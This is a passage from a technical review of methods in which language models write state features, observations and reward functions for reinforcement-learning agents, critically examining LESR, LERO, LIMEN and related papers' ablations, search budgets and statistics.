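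The state features without the intrinsic reward keep most of the MuJoCo gain. On Ant, the features alone reached 5,359, compared with 4,343 for full LESR, so the intrinsic reward may have hurt performance there, although the gap is slightly less than two standard errors. Excluding Swimmer, the features alone average 16% above TD3, and full LESR averages 13% above it. There is little evidence that the intrinsic reward is worth adding for ordinary locomotion tasks.

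Swimmer shows the opposite pattern. The added reward alone brought the score to 160, almost as high as full LESR. The discount factor may explain part of this. The search ranks candidates by the total reward over an episode, while the agent heavily discounts anything more than a few seconds away. An intrinsic reward for continuing to move could partly make up for that discounting, and the search would select it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the features alone reached 132 without changing the objective.

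In the mazes, the state features do not help without the intrinsic reward. An agent that never reaches the target has little chance to learn which features matter, but the intrinsic reward can guide it from the first step.

On FetchPush, nearly all of the improvement comes from the features. The environment reward is the negative distance between the block and the target, so a feature that computes this distance gives the networks the reward directly. The agent already had a useful reward at every step, which may be why adding the intrinsic reward alone made no difference.

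The two Adroit tasks needed both parts, but the results varied so much between seeds that it is hard to conclude anything from them. On the door task, Wang and colleagues also varied the weight of the intrinsic reward between 0.01 and 0.1 and found little effect. The main robotics experiments used 0.2, which is above that range.

### One round without feedback

The version of LESR without feedback gained only 3% on MuJoCo, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that feedback is essential. But that version also had fewer chances of finding a good program, because it had 10 candidates while full LESR had 18.

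The smaller LESR search, with three candidates in each of three rounds, is a closer comparison because it tested nine programs, against ten in the search without feedback. It scored higher on Swimmer (142 to 85), Ant (5,156 to 4,245) and Hopper (3,371 to 2,851), and about the same on HalfCheetah (9,740 to 9,770). This is stronger evidence that feedback helps than the published ablation. Still, each figure seems to come from one search, and a single program that scored well by chance in either search could produce a gap like the one on Swimmer.

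Wang and colleagues also plot the best candidate from each round and report that performance gradually improved over the three rounds. Each round had six candidates, so later rounds did not have more chances to produce a good one. A later section covers experiments that control for the number of attempts more carefully.

### Training on the generated reward alone

Wang and colleagues ran two tests of whether the generated reward could replace the environment reward instead of supplementing it. In the first, they took the best pair of functions from the normal search and trained new agents without the environment reward. In the second, they removed the environment reward from the whole search.

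| Task | TD3 | Best pair, without environment reward | New search without environment reward | Full LESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,680 | 8,920 | 10,253 | 10,614 |
| Hopper | 3,194 | 3,358 | 3,408 | 3,425 |
| Walker2d | 3,952 | 1,924 | 3,866 | 4,433 |
| Ant | 3,533 | 3,518 | 4,779 | 4,343 |
| Swimmer | 84.9 | 25.2 | 51.9 | 164.2 |

In the first test, the generated reward did about as well as the environment reward on Hopper and Ant and slightly worse on HalfCheetah. It reached half of TD3's score on Walker2d and less than a third on Swimmer. The normal search selects intrinsic rewards that work well as a small supplement to the environment reward, with a weight of 0.02. Such a reward can leave out a large part of the task, because the environment reward covers that part.

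The second test fits this explanation. When agents trained on the generated reward alone during the search, performance on Walker2d recovered almost to TD3's level, and performance on Ant was better than with full LESR. Swimmer still failed. The article does not specify how this search ranked its candidates. If it used the environment return, the environment reward still influenced which program was selected, although no agent trained on it.

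### Removing the raw state

In another experiment, the agents received only the generated features, without the original state. Performance on the MuJoCo tasks fell, and Wang and colleagues conclude that agents need both.

The published Swimmer programs make this unsurprising. The features from the third search, for example, include the angular velocities only as squares. Squaring removes the sign, so an agent with only these features can't tell which way its joints are turning. GPT-4 also wrote the features for an agent that would keep the original state, so they didn't need to preserve that information.

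### The cost of the search

Wang and colleagues claim that LESR is highly sample-efficient, meaning that an agent needs little experience to learn. After 300,000 steps, LESR outperformed TD3 by an average of 91% on MuJoCo and 17 points on Gym-Robotics. Most of the MuJoCo gain came from Hopper, where LESR scored 2,705 and TD3 scored 922, and Swimmer, where LESR scored 151 and TD3 scored 50. On HalfCheetah, LESR scored 7,639, while Fujimoto and colleagues' plain TD3 agents averaged 7,715 after the same number of steps.

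These figures leave out the 14.4 million steps of the search that came before the final training run. An agent trained for 300,000 steps with the winning code has therefore required 14.7 million steps in total, 49 times as many as the TD3 agent in the comparison. For someone who needs a single trained agent, LESR is much less sample-efficient than TD3, unless TD3 can't learn the task at all. On FetchPush, TD3 was still at 7% after a million steps, but Wang and colleagues did not test it with 15 million.

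The search can reduce the total number of training steps if many agents use the same code. On Swimmer, a LESR agent scored more after 300,000 steps than a TD3 agent did after a million, which saves at least 700,000 steps per agent. At that rate, about 21 agents would save as many steps as the search used, whereas changing the discount factor requires no search.

### Moving the code to PPO and SAC

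Wang and colleagues expected the code LESR generates to work with other learning algorithms too, because LESR's prompts contain no information about the algorithm. One could then search for code using a basic algorithm and reuse it with the others.

The LESR experiments reused the best functions from the TD3 searches, without any further search, to train agents with PPO and SAC. SAC ("soft actor-critic") resembles TD3 but also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. On the six robotics tasks, the average success rate rose by 34 points with PPO and 20 points with SAC.

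The success rate on FetchPush again improved, from 6% to 81% with PPO and from 6% to 59% with SAC. The largest change was on the door task, where PPO went from almost no successes to 95%. The exception was the hammer task, where PPO stayed below 1% with or without the code. In the mazes, success rates for both algorithms rose from about zero to between 9% and 16%.

This is some of the best evidence for LESR, because code that only compensated for a quirk of TD3 would be unlikely to help two other algorithms. Booth and colleagues found that the ranking of rewards can change completely with the algorithm. The winning LESR programs were still better than no program under PPO and SAC, but the experiment did not test whether they would still have beaten the other 17 candidates. There are no transfer results for the MuJoCo tasks, so it's unknown whether the Swimmer code helps an agent that doesn't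 use TD3.

The same results show that the choice of algorithm can matter more than LESR. In the hammer task, SAC succeeded in 75% of attempts with the original state and reward, while TD3 succeeded in 28%. LESR raised TD3's success rate to 53%.

### Two new tasks for the walker

All 11 benchmark tasks are well known, and GPT-4 may have seen features and rewards for them in its training data. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested two behaviours that the standard tasks don't include, having the two-legged walker jump in place and stand with its legs apart. GPT-4 wrote the functions in one round, without feedback, and the agents trained for 300,000 steps.

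Wang and colleagues report that the walker does both in the published animations, but they give no success rate and no comparison with another method. The test shows that the method can produce a usable program for a simple new request, but not how reliably.

### Little outside testing

There appears to be no independent replication of these experiments, and later papers on similar methods tend not to use LESR as a baseline. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Composite Neural Architecture Search for Multi-Source RL State Encoding*, describe LESR as close to their own goal but don't run it. Their system, LACER, uses a language model to design the neural networks that process an agent's inputs, whereas LESR uses one to write features as code. As in LESR, the model receives more than a score after each round. LACER's feedback includes the average reward and information about the features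 each part of the network produces.

In a traffic-control task with 50 candidates per method and eight seeds, LACER beat an expert's design and four other network architecture search methods, but the average traffic speeds were all between about 4.9 and 5.1. The experiment didn't include LESR, so it can't show whether generated features or generated networks work better.

Yoon and colleagues compare their generated observations and actions with handcrafted ones. Jaswal and colleagues compare a joint search for observations and rewards with a search for either one alone. They write that, to their knowledge, no earlier work searched jointly over programs for both, starting from the raw simulator state. LESR generated both kinds of program in 2024, but it added them to an existing state and reward, whereas Jaswal and colleagues' system has to write the agent's entire input and reward.

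## Searching for observations and rewards together

LESR adds new features to the original state and an intrinsic reward to the environment reward. Later methods differ mainly in how much they let the language model write. LERO applies LESR's approach to teams of agents, two other methods change only the reward, and LIMEN has the model write the agent's whole input and whole reward.

### Extra inputs for a team of agents

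When several agents work together, each usually observes only part of the scene, and a shared score doesn't show which of them earned it. Wei, Shan and Li (2025), in *LERO*, had OpenAI's o3-mini write one program for each problem. The reward program gives agent $i$

$$R_i = \alpha_i R_{\text{local}} + (1-\alpha_i) R_{\text{global}}$$

where $R_{\text{local}}$ scores the agent's own behaviour, $R_{\text{global}}$ scores the team, and $\alpha_i$ sets the balance. The other program computes extra inputs, which the system appends to each agent's observation. The search runs for four rounds of three candidates, and each new prompt includes the code and results of the best ones so far.

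Both test tasks take place on a flat surface with three landmarks. In Spread, three agents have to cover as many landmarks as they can. In Reference, two agents each have to reach a landmark that only the partner knows, so they have to communicate. The table shows the percentage of landmarks the agents covered after training with each of three standard algorithms for teams (MAPPO, VDN and QMIX).

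| Task and algorithm | Original task | New rewards only | New inputs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, MAPPO | 24.0 | 32.0 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| Spread, VDN | 38.0 | 36.6 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Spread, QMIX | 24.0 | 34.6 | 34.0 | 48.0 |
| Reference, MAPPO | 23.0 | 24.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Reference, VDN | 23.0 | 38.0 | not reported | 83.0 |
| Reference, QMIX | 29.0 | 31.1 | 40.1 | 40.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the two parts together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. The table supports this only for QMIX on Spread. In four of the other five rows, the new inputs alone score the same as both parts together, so the generated reward added nothing. The remaining row has the largest gain but lacks a result for the new inputs alone. The table also omits standard deviations, and two of the three final scores in the round-by-round results for Reference are lower than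 those in the table.

Part of the gain may come from giving the input program other agents' observations. In the formulas, the program uses only an agent's own observations, but the prompt defines its input as the observations of all agents. One program that the search produced for Reference identifies each agent's assigned landmark and compares the two agents' distances from their goals. If it takes an agent's landmark from the partner's observation, that agent receives the information that the task was designed to make it ask for, and the score would rise because the task had become easier.

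### Factors from the model, weights from the data

Some of the researchers behind LESR used generated code differently in a paper for the AAAI conference in 2025. Qu, Jiang and colleagues, in *Latent Reward*, studied tasks in which the agent receives a single score at the end of an episode and has to work out which steps earned it. GPT-4o writes a function $\phi(s,a)$ that returns about five numbers, each measuring one aspect of performance. For a humanoid that has to stand up, these include its height and its stability. A neural network $f$ then turns the numbers into a reward for each step. It learns by minimising

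$$\Big(R - \sum_t f\big(\phi(s_t, a_t)\big)\Big)^2$$

over recorded episodes, where $R$ is the episode's score. The rewards for the steps should therefore add up to the score.

In LESR, a penalty with the wrong sign goes directly into the agent's reward. Here the language model chooses only the factors, and the network can reverse a factor's effect or ignore it if that fits the scores better. But the network receives only the output of $\phi$, so it can't recover a factor that the code leaves out. The paper's theoretical guarantee assumes that no needed factor is missing, so that some function of $\phi(s,a)$ gives the true reward exactly. Under that assumption, the error bounds shrink because $\phi$ has fewer possible values than the full state and action.

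In this method, GPT-4o writes several versions of the code, combines them into one, and repairs it until it runs on a sample of states. Without the repairs, between 0% and 40% of the functions ran, depending on the task. The method has no feedback rounds.

On four MuJoCo tasks, TD3 agents trained with these rewards did better than agents trained with earlier methods of dividing an episode's score among its steps. On some tasks they also beat agents that received the true reward at every step. Qu and colleagues attribute this to factors such as stability, which the true reward leaves out. That can't be the whole explanation, because the network learns only to reproduce the score, so it gives weight to stability only if that helps the prediction. Spreading the same total differently over the steps may also make learning easier.

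They also measured how closely the factors correlate with the true reward. In the humanoid task, the average correlation was 0.49 for the generated factors and 0.20 for the 376 entries of the state. A short list tends to get a higher average, and the average doesn't show whether the list leaves out anything important. In a task where agents chase prey, the factors' average correlation was only 0.12.

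### Choosing the variables for a reward

A robot simulator may offer dozens of variables that a reward could use, and Eureka's prompt includes no record of which ones GPT-4 has already tried. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds such a record. The method searches over which state variables the reward program uses and which operations it performs on them. The agent's inputs stay the same, despite the word "observation" in the title.

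The record is a table that lists how many rewards have used each variable and how much the variable has contributed to success. To calculate the contribution, the system divides each reward's success rate equally among its variables. A reward with four variables and 80% success adds 0.2 to each, including any that did nothing. A useless variable can therefore look valuable if it often appears in the same rewards as a useful one. The prompt encourages GPT-4 to choose high-contribution variables that it has seldom used.

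In odd rounds, GPT-4 looks for different variables. In even rounds, it keeps the variables of the best reward and changes the formula if that reward has passed a success threshold. Otherwise, it continues looking for variables. Changing only one thing in a round makes the candidates within it easier to compare.

Heng and colleagues compared the method with Eureka on the 20 Dexterity tasks with two robot hands, giving each method five rounds of 16 candidates. The new method did better on nine tasks, equally well on five and worse on six. If the two were equally good, the new one would win at least nine of the 15 untied tasks by chance about 30% of the time. Heng and colleagues attribute the losses to thresholds that were too high. Lowering the threshold reversed two of the losses, but they made this change after seeing the results.

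Another part of the method addresses the error in the DoorCloseOutward task, whose official description states the wrong goal. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 compares the description with the code that measures success and rewrites the description to match. In the ablation, this step helped only slightly on average.

### LIMEN: writing the whole interface

Jaswal and colleagues call what an agent observes together with how it is rewarded its *interface*. Their system, LIMEN, searches for a pair of programs. The observation program $\phi$ turns the simulator's state into the agent's entire input, up to 512 numbers. The reward program $R$ computes the entire reward from the state, the action and the next state. The search looks for the pair

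$$(\phi^*, R^*) = \arg\max_{\phi,\,R}\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\pi_{\phi,R})\big]$$

where $\pi_{\phi,R}$ is the policy that results from training with this pair, $F$ is the success metric, and the average covers the chance variation between training runs. As in Eureka, training maximises $R$ and the search maximises $F$, which neither program can change. Someone still has to supply $F$, and Jaswal and colleagues name this as a limitation.

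Each run of the search has 30 iterations with one new candidate in each:

1. The system picks an earlier pair of programs as the parent.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives the parent and feedback on earlier candidates, and writes an improved pair.
3. The system checks that the code runs and returns outputs of the right shape.
4. PPO trains three agents from scratch, each with a different random seed.
5. The average success rate of the three agents becomes the pair's score.

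On the gridworld tasks, a short training run first removes candidates with almost no success. The calls to the language model for one search cost about 3 to 11 dollars. Training takes one to three GPU hours on the gridworlds and six to seven hours on the robot tasks. For the four-legged robot, 30 candidates with three agents each and 25 million steps per agent take up to 2.25 billion steps, over 150 times LESR's search budget. A search this large is practical only because thousands of copies of the simulator run in parallel.

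The prompt contains the parent's code, success rate, reward and number of inputs. It also includes the best programs so far, recent failures with their error messages, and notes on whether training was unstable or had stopped improving. Jaswal and colleagues show in their appendix that the advice in the prompt depends on the parent's success rate. At 0% the model should redesign the observation or the reward, between 60% and 90% it should make targeted changes, and above 90% it should simplify.

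### An archive of different programs

A search that always revises its best program can get stuck refining one idea. To avoid this, LIMEN uses a method called MAP-Elites, which stores pairs of observation and reward programs in a grid. One axis is the number of values in the observation, in bands of 50. The other is the length of the reward program, measured by the number of nodes in its syntax tree (the code represented as a tree of operations and variables). Each cell keeps only its highest-scoring pair, so a pair with 200 inputs and a long reward can't replace one with ten inputs and a short reward.

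LIMEN also divides the archive into "islands" that evolve separately and exchange their best pairs at intervals. It chooses 70% of parents from the whole archive, favouring high scores, and 30% at random from the local island.

A run typically fills 15 to 20 cells with its 30 candidates, so most cells have little competition. Size is also only a rough guide to whether two programs differ, since two rewards of equal length can favour opposite behaviour and still share a cell. The only published comparison without the archive also removes the feedback between candidates, so the archive's own contribution is unknown.

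### One interface that the search found

The easiest task is to pick up a blue pyramid on a 9 × 9 board within 80 steps. The winning observation has 174 numbers, more than the 162 needed to describe the whole board with two numbers per cell. They include the agent's position and direction, the offset and distance to the pyramid, and what lies directly in front of the agent. Another 147 numbers describe the surrounding 7 × 7 cells, with three per cell for the type of object, its colour, and whether the cell holds the blue pyramid.

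The reward has five terms:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| the agent picks up the pyramid | 10 |
| the agent moves closer | 0.5 × the reduction in distance |
| the agent comes next to the pyramid | 0.5 |
| the agent faces the pyramid | 1 at every step |
| a step passes | −0.005 |

Jaswal and colleagues write that this shaping preserves the best policy, but the shaping in the published code doesn't. Its fourth term adds 1 to the reward at every step while the agent faces the pyramid. With 70 steps left and the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, standing and looking at the pyramid gives a discounted return of about 50, while picking it up at once gives 10. The best behaviour under this reward is to wait until the last step and then pick it up.

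The agents nevertheless succeeded in 99% of episodes. An untrained agent chooses almost at random among six actions, and three of them (turning left, turning right and picking up) end the bonus, so it seldom faces the pyramid for long. An agent trained with PPO can therefore learn to take the 10 points before it discovers the value of waiting. The success metric also doesn't measure speed, so agents that waited and then picked up the pyramid in time would still have counted as successful. Longer training or a better algorithm could expose the flaw.

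The search can also correct the structure of a reward. In one task, a four-legged robot has to stay in place while something pushes it. An early reward gave credit for being near the starting point only if the robot was upright, so the robot got no guidance on where to be while it was still learning to stand. A later version gave this credit regardless of posture and also added new inputs, and the success rate rose from 32% to 55%.

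### Results on five tasks

Jaswal and colleagues designed five tasks for the experiment. Three are gridworlds:

- **Easy** is the pyramid task.
- **Medium** requires the agent to put a yellow pyramid next to a green square.
- **Hard** has four rooms. A blue pyramid turns into a green ball when the agent picks it up, and the ball has to end up next to a yellow hexagon.

The other two use MuJoCo:

- **Panda** is a robot arm that has to follow a moving target with an average error below 2 centimetres.
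- **Go1** is the robot that has to withstand pushes. It must stay upright for 500 steps and remain within 10 centimetres of its starting point on average.

They also ran searches that changed only the observation or only the reward. They then trained ten new agents with the best result of each search, which removes much of the effect of luck in choosing the best result. The table shows the success rates in percent.

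| Task | Both | Observation only | Reward only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99 | 97–100 | 55 or more | 55 or more |
| Medium | 99 | 99 | 19 | 9 |
| Hard | 85 | 33 | 1 | 7 |
| Panda | 45 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Go1 | 48 | 7 | 44 | 7 |

(The positions of the single-search results on Hard and Go1 are an inference from Jaswal and colleagues' discussion of what limited each task.)

The joint search was the only one that never failed badly, which is useful when nobody knows in advance whether the inputs or the reward is the problem. Jaswal and colleagues also write that it consistently did better than the alternatives, but the table doesn't support this. The joint search was well ahead of both single searches only on Hard, and on Panda it was 25 points behind the reward search.

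The result on Hard is also the least reliable. Two of five repeats of the joint search found interfaces with 76% and 69% success, and the other three never reached 10%. The main result uses the best of the five, which rose to 85% with longer training. The single searches have no published repeats, so the observation search might also have done much better or worse on another attempt.

Running both single searches and keeping the better result would average about 69% over the five tasks, compared with 75% for the joint search. Without the Hard task, it would average 78%, compared with 73%. The two searches would need twice the computation, but much of the case for searching jointly depends on that one task.

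The Panda results also show how luck can affect which candidate a search selects. The joint search's best pair scored 67% during the search but only 45% when ten new agents trained with it for the same number of steps. The reward search's result stayed at about 70%. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that the joint search's observation was too complex and suggest penalising large observations.

### When each part mattered

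The observation search's score of zero on Panda follows almost directly from the test's design. The search kept the original reward, which the arm receives only if its average error over a whole episode is below 2 centimetres. An untrained arm practically never achieves that, so all its rewards are zero and no choice of inputs can help. The LESR ablation had the same result in the mazes, where new features did not help without an intrinsic reward.

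In the gridworlds, the new observation gives the agent information it didn't have before. By default, the agent receives only the 7 × 7 cells around it, but the generated program can read the entire board. On Hard, the program gives the agent the hexagon's position even when the hexagon is in another room. Jaswal and colleagues conclude that the default view lacks structured information about how objects relate to each other. The default view also leaves out any objects beyond those cells, and the experiments don't separate the effects of these two limitations. Training an agent on the unprocessed full board would have separated them.

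The robot observations use similar inside information. The Go1 observations include the force of the current push, and the Panda observations include future positions of the target, calculated from the formula for its path. Jaswal and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot may not have access to this data.

They also trained new agents with the same interfaces on harder versions of the robot tasks. Doubling the force of the pushes reduced Go1's success rate from 50% to 18%. A faster target reduced Panda's from 54% to 45%, and a larger path reduced it to 30%. The interfaces still worked to some extent, but without other interfaces for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the interface and how much from the harder task.

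### Designing actions and racing candidates

The agent's actions are also a design choice. *Agent^2* (2025) prompts a language model once to transform the observations and again to write new actions, with code that converts them into the environment's original actions. LOAM, which Yoon and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, also generates both observations and actions but does not change the reward. On two collections of simulated robot tasks, HumanoidBench and Isaac Lab, its agents learned faster and reached higher final scores than agents with handmade observations and actions.

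LIMEN trains every candidate that passes its early checks for the full number of steps. LOAM instead shifts training resources to the most promising candidates as results come in. A simple version of this approach might train eight candidates for a million steps each, then train the best four for another million each, then the best two, and then the best one. This takes 15 million steps, compared with 32 million for training all eight for four million steps each. The last candidate is already a trained agent by the end, so the search doesn't need a separate final run.

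A race can eliminate a design that starts slowly but would have ended up best. This is a particular concern with generated actions, because simple actions may be easy to learn but rule out movements the robot needs later. That limitation would only show up near the end of training.

### Adding to the state or replacing it

LESR and LERO searched for observation and reward programs together, over several rounds of feedback, before Jaswal and colleagues claimed to be the first to do so. Both systems added the generated inputs to the original ones, so the claim holds at most for systems that write the agent's whole observation. Jaswal and colleagues cite both papers, but they list LESR among methods that learn neural representations and leave the agent's observations unchanged. LESR's representations are actually Python programs that change the agent's inputs. Wei and colleagues had earlier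 made a similar claim for LERO without citing LESR.

Appending features is the safer choice because the agent keeps all its original information. Any policy that was possible before is still possible, since the network can ignore the new inputs. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025) takes this approach, adding a language model's hints to the observation so that the agent can learn to follow or ignore them. However, appending can only make the input larger, and the network still has to learn which of the original numbers don't matter.

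Replacing the observation with the output of a function $\phi$ can remove information from the policy's input. If $\phi$ gives two states the same output, a policy without memory has to treat them alike. This helps when the states differ only in something irrelevant. For example, an agent that receives only its offset from a target can use what it learns in one corner of an empty board everywhere else. If the board has walls, however, the same offset may require different routes in different places, and the agent can't tell those places apart.

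LIMEN's observation for Hard carries this risk. It gives the direction of the current target and the 5 × 5 cells around the agent, but no map of the walls and doors beyond them. The agents still succeeded in 85% of episodes, perhaps because their networks have a memory and can learn the way. The search also offers some protection, since a pair that leaves out something essential will score badly. But the score is available only after training, and it may not reveal the omission of information that matters only in rare situations.

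Replacing the observation also doesn't guarantee a smaller input, since the replacement for the pyramid task has 174 numbers. The LESR agents that lost their original state did worse, but GPT-4 had written their features to be added to that state. No published experiment has compared appended features with a replaced observation using the same search, so it remains unclear which works better.

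## Does feedback help more than another attempt?

Eureka, LESR and LIMEN all test many programs, keep the highest-scoring one, and report results to the language model between tests. Either the selection or the feedback could explain why the final program is better than the early ones. Feedback is worth having only if it produces better programs than using the same number of training runs on fresh attempts from the original prompt.

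### How choosing the best raises the score

Suppose a search tests 18 programs, as LESR does, and all 18 are equally good. Their scores still differ because training involves chance. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 18 is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. With a mean return of 4,000 and a standard deviation of 500, the winner would score about 4,900 in the search, but only about 4,000 when retrained with new random seeds.

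Even if the feedback were useless, the best score so far would tend to rise with each round. With six programs per round, it would be on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean score after one round, 1.63 after two and 1.82 after three.

If the programs really differ in quality, choosing the best one produces a real gain even without feedback. A fair test has to give feedback and independent attempts the same number of training runs, then retrain the winning programs with new seeds. Eureka's comparison with 32 first attempts and the two small LESR searches matched the number of candidates at least roughly. These comparisons favoured feedback, but on little data.

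*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reports such comparisons outside reinforcement learning. In one experiment, several methods searched for programs that call a small language model repeatedly to answer competition maths questions. The accuracy of every method's winning program fell by more than 10% between the questions used in the search and a new set. The accuracy of a simple majority vote, which no search had selected, fell by only about 5%. The winning programs also scored lower on the original questions when tested ten times instead of three, so they had won partly by luck.

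Independent attempts also did well against ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate search that evolves programs. With a budget of $20 per problem, they matched or beat it on four of nine mathematical problems, and they beat it on eight of ten optimisation problems. But in ten machine learning competitions, they matched a purpose-built search only twice, while a simple method that includes earlier working programs in the prompt matched it six times. Whether earlier results help seems to depend on the task.

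### A loop built around common mistakes

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from LESR's) reports the most detailed test for reward programs. It covers nine MiniGrid gridworlds and four MuJoCo tasks. In the main experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the rewards and PPO trained the agents, whose inputs stayed the same throughout.

Most of the analysis concerns two gridworlds. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. KeyCorridor also has several steps and requires the agent to find its way along a corridor. The environment reward comes only at the end. The loop works as follows:

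1. Haiku writes a reward program.
2. PPO trains an agent with it in a short probe run of 500 episodes, or 200 on MuJoCo.
3. If the agent succeeds in at least 95% of episodes, the loop stops. Otherwise, Haiku receives the program, the success rate, the average reward and any automatic warnings, and writes a revision.
4. After at most three revisions, a new agent trains with the latest program, for 3,000 episodes on the gridworlds.

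LESR and Eureka keep the best program, but this loop uses its third revision for full training without probing it first, even if an earlier version worked better.

Simple rules trigger the warnings:

| Warning | Condition in the probe run |
|---|---|
| possible reward hacking | average reward above 0.5, but success below 20% |
| shaping too weak | average reward below 0.1 and success below 10% |
| learning has stalled | success between 10% and 70%, with almost no improvement after more than 1,000 episodes |

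The last warning can never appear after a probe of 500 episodes, so only the other two were active in the gridworlds.

The warnings accompany a taxonomy of mistakes that Wang, Tang and colleagues found by reading generated programs. Two mistakes were common. In *reward flooding*, small rewards at every step add up and outweigh the reward for finishing. One DoorKey program gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and finished only about 5% of the time. In the other, the program uses the interface incorrectly, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. Some programs also had rewards too small to guide the agent, but this was rarer and harder to distinguish from ordinary training failure.

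One DoorKey run shows how the loop can repair a program. Haiku's first version gave a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, but it also gave 0.01 for every step the agent held the key while the door was closed. The probe agent succeeded 29% of the time. The first revision removed the reward for holding the key and added one for progress across the grid, and success rose to 67%. The next revision raised the main bonuses, and success rose to 78%. The last dropped the continuous exploration bonuses and added a penalty for standing still too long. After full training, the agent succeeded 99% of the time.

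### Feedback or better instructions?

Wang, Tang and colleagues compared the full loop with versions that lacked some of its parts. The table shows average success rates in percent, mostly over ten seeds.

| Version | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No added reward | 2.3 | 11.7 |
| One attempt | 58.3 | 31.2 |
| One attempt, trained for 4,500 episodes | 57.9 | 54.8 |
| Revisions with numbers only | 68.6 | 11.5 |
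| Revisions with numbers and a fixed list of common mistakes | 87.6 | 70.7 |
| Best of three attempts | 92.3 | 60.1 |
| Revisions with numbers, list and warnings | 97.6 | 86.7 |
| Reward written by hand | 100.0 | 29.2 |

The full loop uses up to 4,500 episodes, including its probes, so the third row matches its training budget. Longer training made no difference on DoorKey but accounts for some of the gain on KeyCorridor.

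On KeyCorridor, revisions based only on the success rate and average reward did worse than a single attempt. Adding the fixed list, which is the same in every run, recovered most of the gain. The warnings added another 10 points on DoorKey and 16 on KeyCorridor, but differences this large could easily be chance (p = 0.33 and 0.34). A single failed run with the fixed list accounts for much of the DoorKey gap.

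The list warns against rewards at every step, explains what some action numbers mean in MiniGrid and recommends tracking the agent's position. The researchers had learned these things from earlier failures. The list isn't really feedback, because it contains nothing about how the agent trained. The prompt for a single attempt didn't include it, so the rise from 58.3% to 97.6% on DoorKey combines the effects of feedback and better instructions.

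The prompt can greatly affect the results of such searches. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on a circle-packing problem with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, and with a plainer one. ShinkaEvolve found the best known result in all three runs with the hints and in one of three without them.

The KeyCorridor result for the full loop is also unstable. Wang, Tang and colleagues reran the loop with its default settings as the starting point for several other experiments, using three to five seeds each time. Success on DoorKey was always at least 93%, but the KeyCorridor averages were 71%, 55%, 53%, 40% and 35%. The 86.7% in the table is higher than all five, so the loop's usual success rate on KeyCorridor is probably much lower.

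An experiment that removed warnings shows how much results can vary by chance. Success on KeyCorridor fell from 71% to 18% when the warning about stalled learning was removed, although this warning never appears in the default probes. The drop must therefore have come from different programs and different training runs. Removing the warning about reward hacking raised success from 71% to 100%. Wang, Tang and colleagues suspect that false alarms had caused harmful revisions, but with three seeds the increase could also be chance.

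In the other gridworlds, revisions made less difference. On UnlockPickup, another task with a key and a door, they raised success from 15.8% to 24.3%. Agents without added reward did best on LavaGap, where the agent has to avoid lava, and on FourRooms. On two harder tasks, success stayed below 1% with every method.

### Three attempts against three revisions

In the best-of-three version, Haiku wrote three independent programs, and the best one after a 500-episode probe of each went on to full training. This version used as many episodes as the full loop. The full loop scored 5 points higher on DoorKey and 27 points higher on KeyCorridor, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.51 and 0.11). On UnlockPickup, both reached 24.3%.

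A short calculation suggests why selection works so well on DoorKey. The single attempts had an average of 58.3% and a standard deviation of 47 points, which is possible only if most runs ended close to 0% or 100%. If 58.3% of programs solve the task and a probe always identifies one that does, three attempts should succeed with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.583)^3 \approx 0.93$$

The measured result on DoorKey was 92.3%. Four attempts should reach 97%, and the full loop, which also writes up to four programs, reached 97.6%, so feedback achieved about as much as the same number of fresh attempts would have. For KeyCorridor, the same calculation gives 67% for three attempts, compared with a measured 60.1%, and 78% for four.

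Both approaches depend on short probes, which can favour the wrong program. In *RHyVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) copied a partly trained agent several times, trained each copy briefly with a different reward and compared the results. On a cabinet-opening task for a robot arm, the ranking was unreliable while the agent was weak, or favoured a reward that helps only at the start. Later, a different reward consistently ranked first.

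A short probe can select a reward that gets the agent moving over one that would teach it to finish the task. On the cabinet task, starting with the early reward and switching to the later one raised final success from about 2% to 16% over eight seeds. The best time to switch varied between sets of rewards.

Longer probes may also have helped on KeyCorridor. The success rate was 49% with probes of 300 episodes, 40% with 500 and 100% with 800, again with only three seeds each.

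### The same prompt for both sides

Wang, Tang and colleagues then ran a stricter test in which the single attempt received the same instructions as the revisions. The new prompt explained every action and every variable available to the reward program and gave general advice on avoiding the common mistakes. Each pair of runs also started from the same program and used the same training seed. They tested Haiku 4.5 and two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table shows success rates in percent over ten pairs.

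| Model and task | One attempt | With revisions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, DoorKey | 79.2 | 94.6 | +15.4 |
| Haiku 4.5, KeyCorridor | 52.1 | 46.5 | −5.6 |
| Opus 5, DoorKey | 91.1 | 99.9 | +8.8 |
| Opus 5, KeyCorridor | 84.2 | 99.9 | +15.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DoorKey | 99.5 | 99.6 | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, KeyCorridor | 62.7 | 77.9 | +15.2 |

With the better prompt, Haiku's single attempts improved by about 21 points on both tasks, without any feedback. On DoorKey, the stronger models' attempts left even less for feedback to correct.

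None of the six differences is statistically significant after correcting for running six tests. Feedback may still help, since five of the six differences are positive and the average is about 8 points, but ten pairs are too few to measure an effect of that size when results vary this much.

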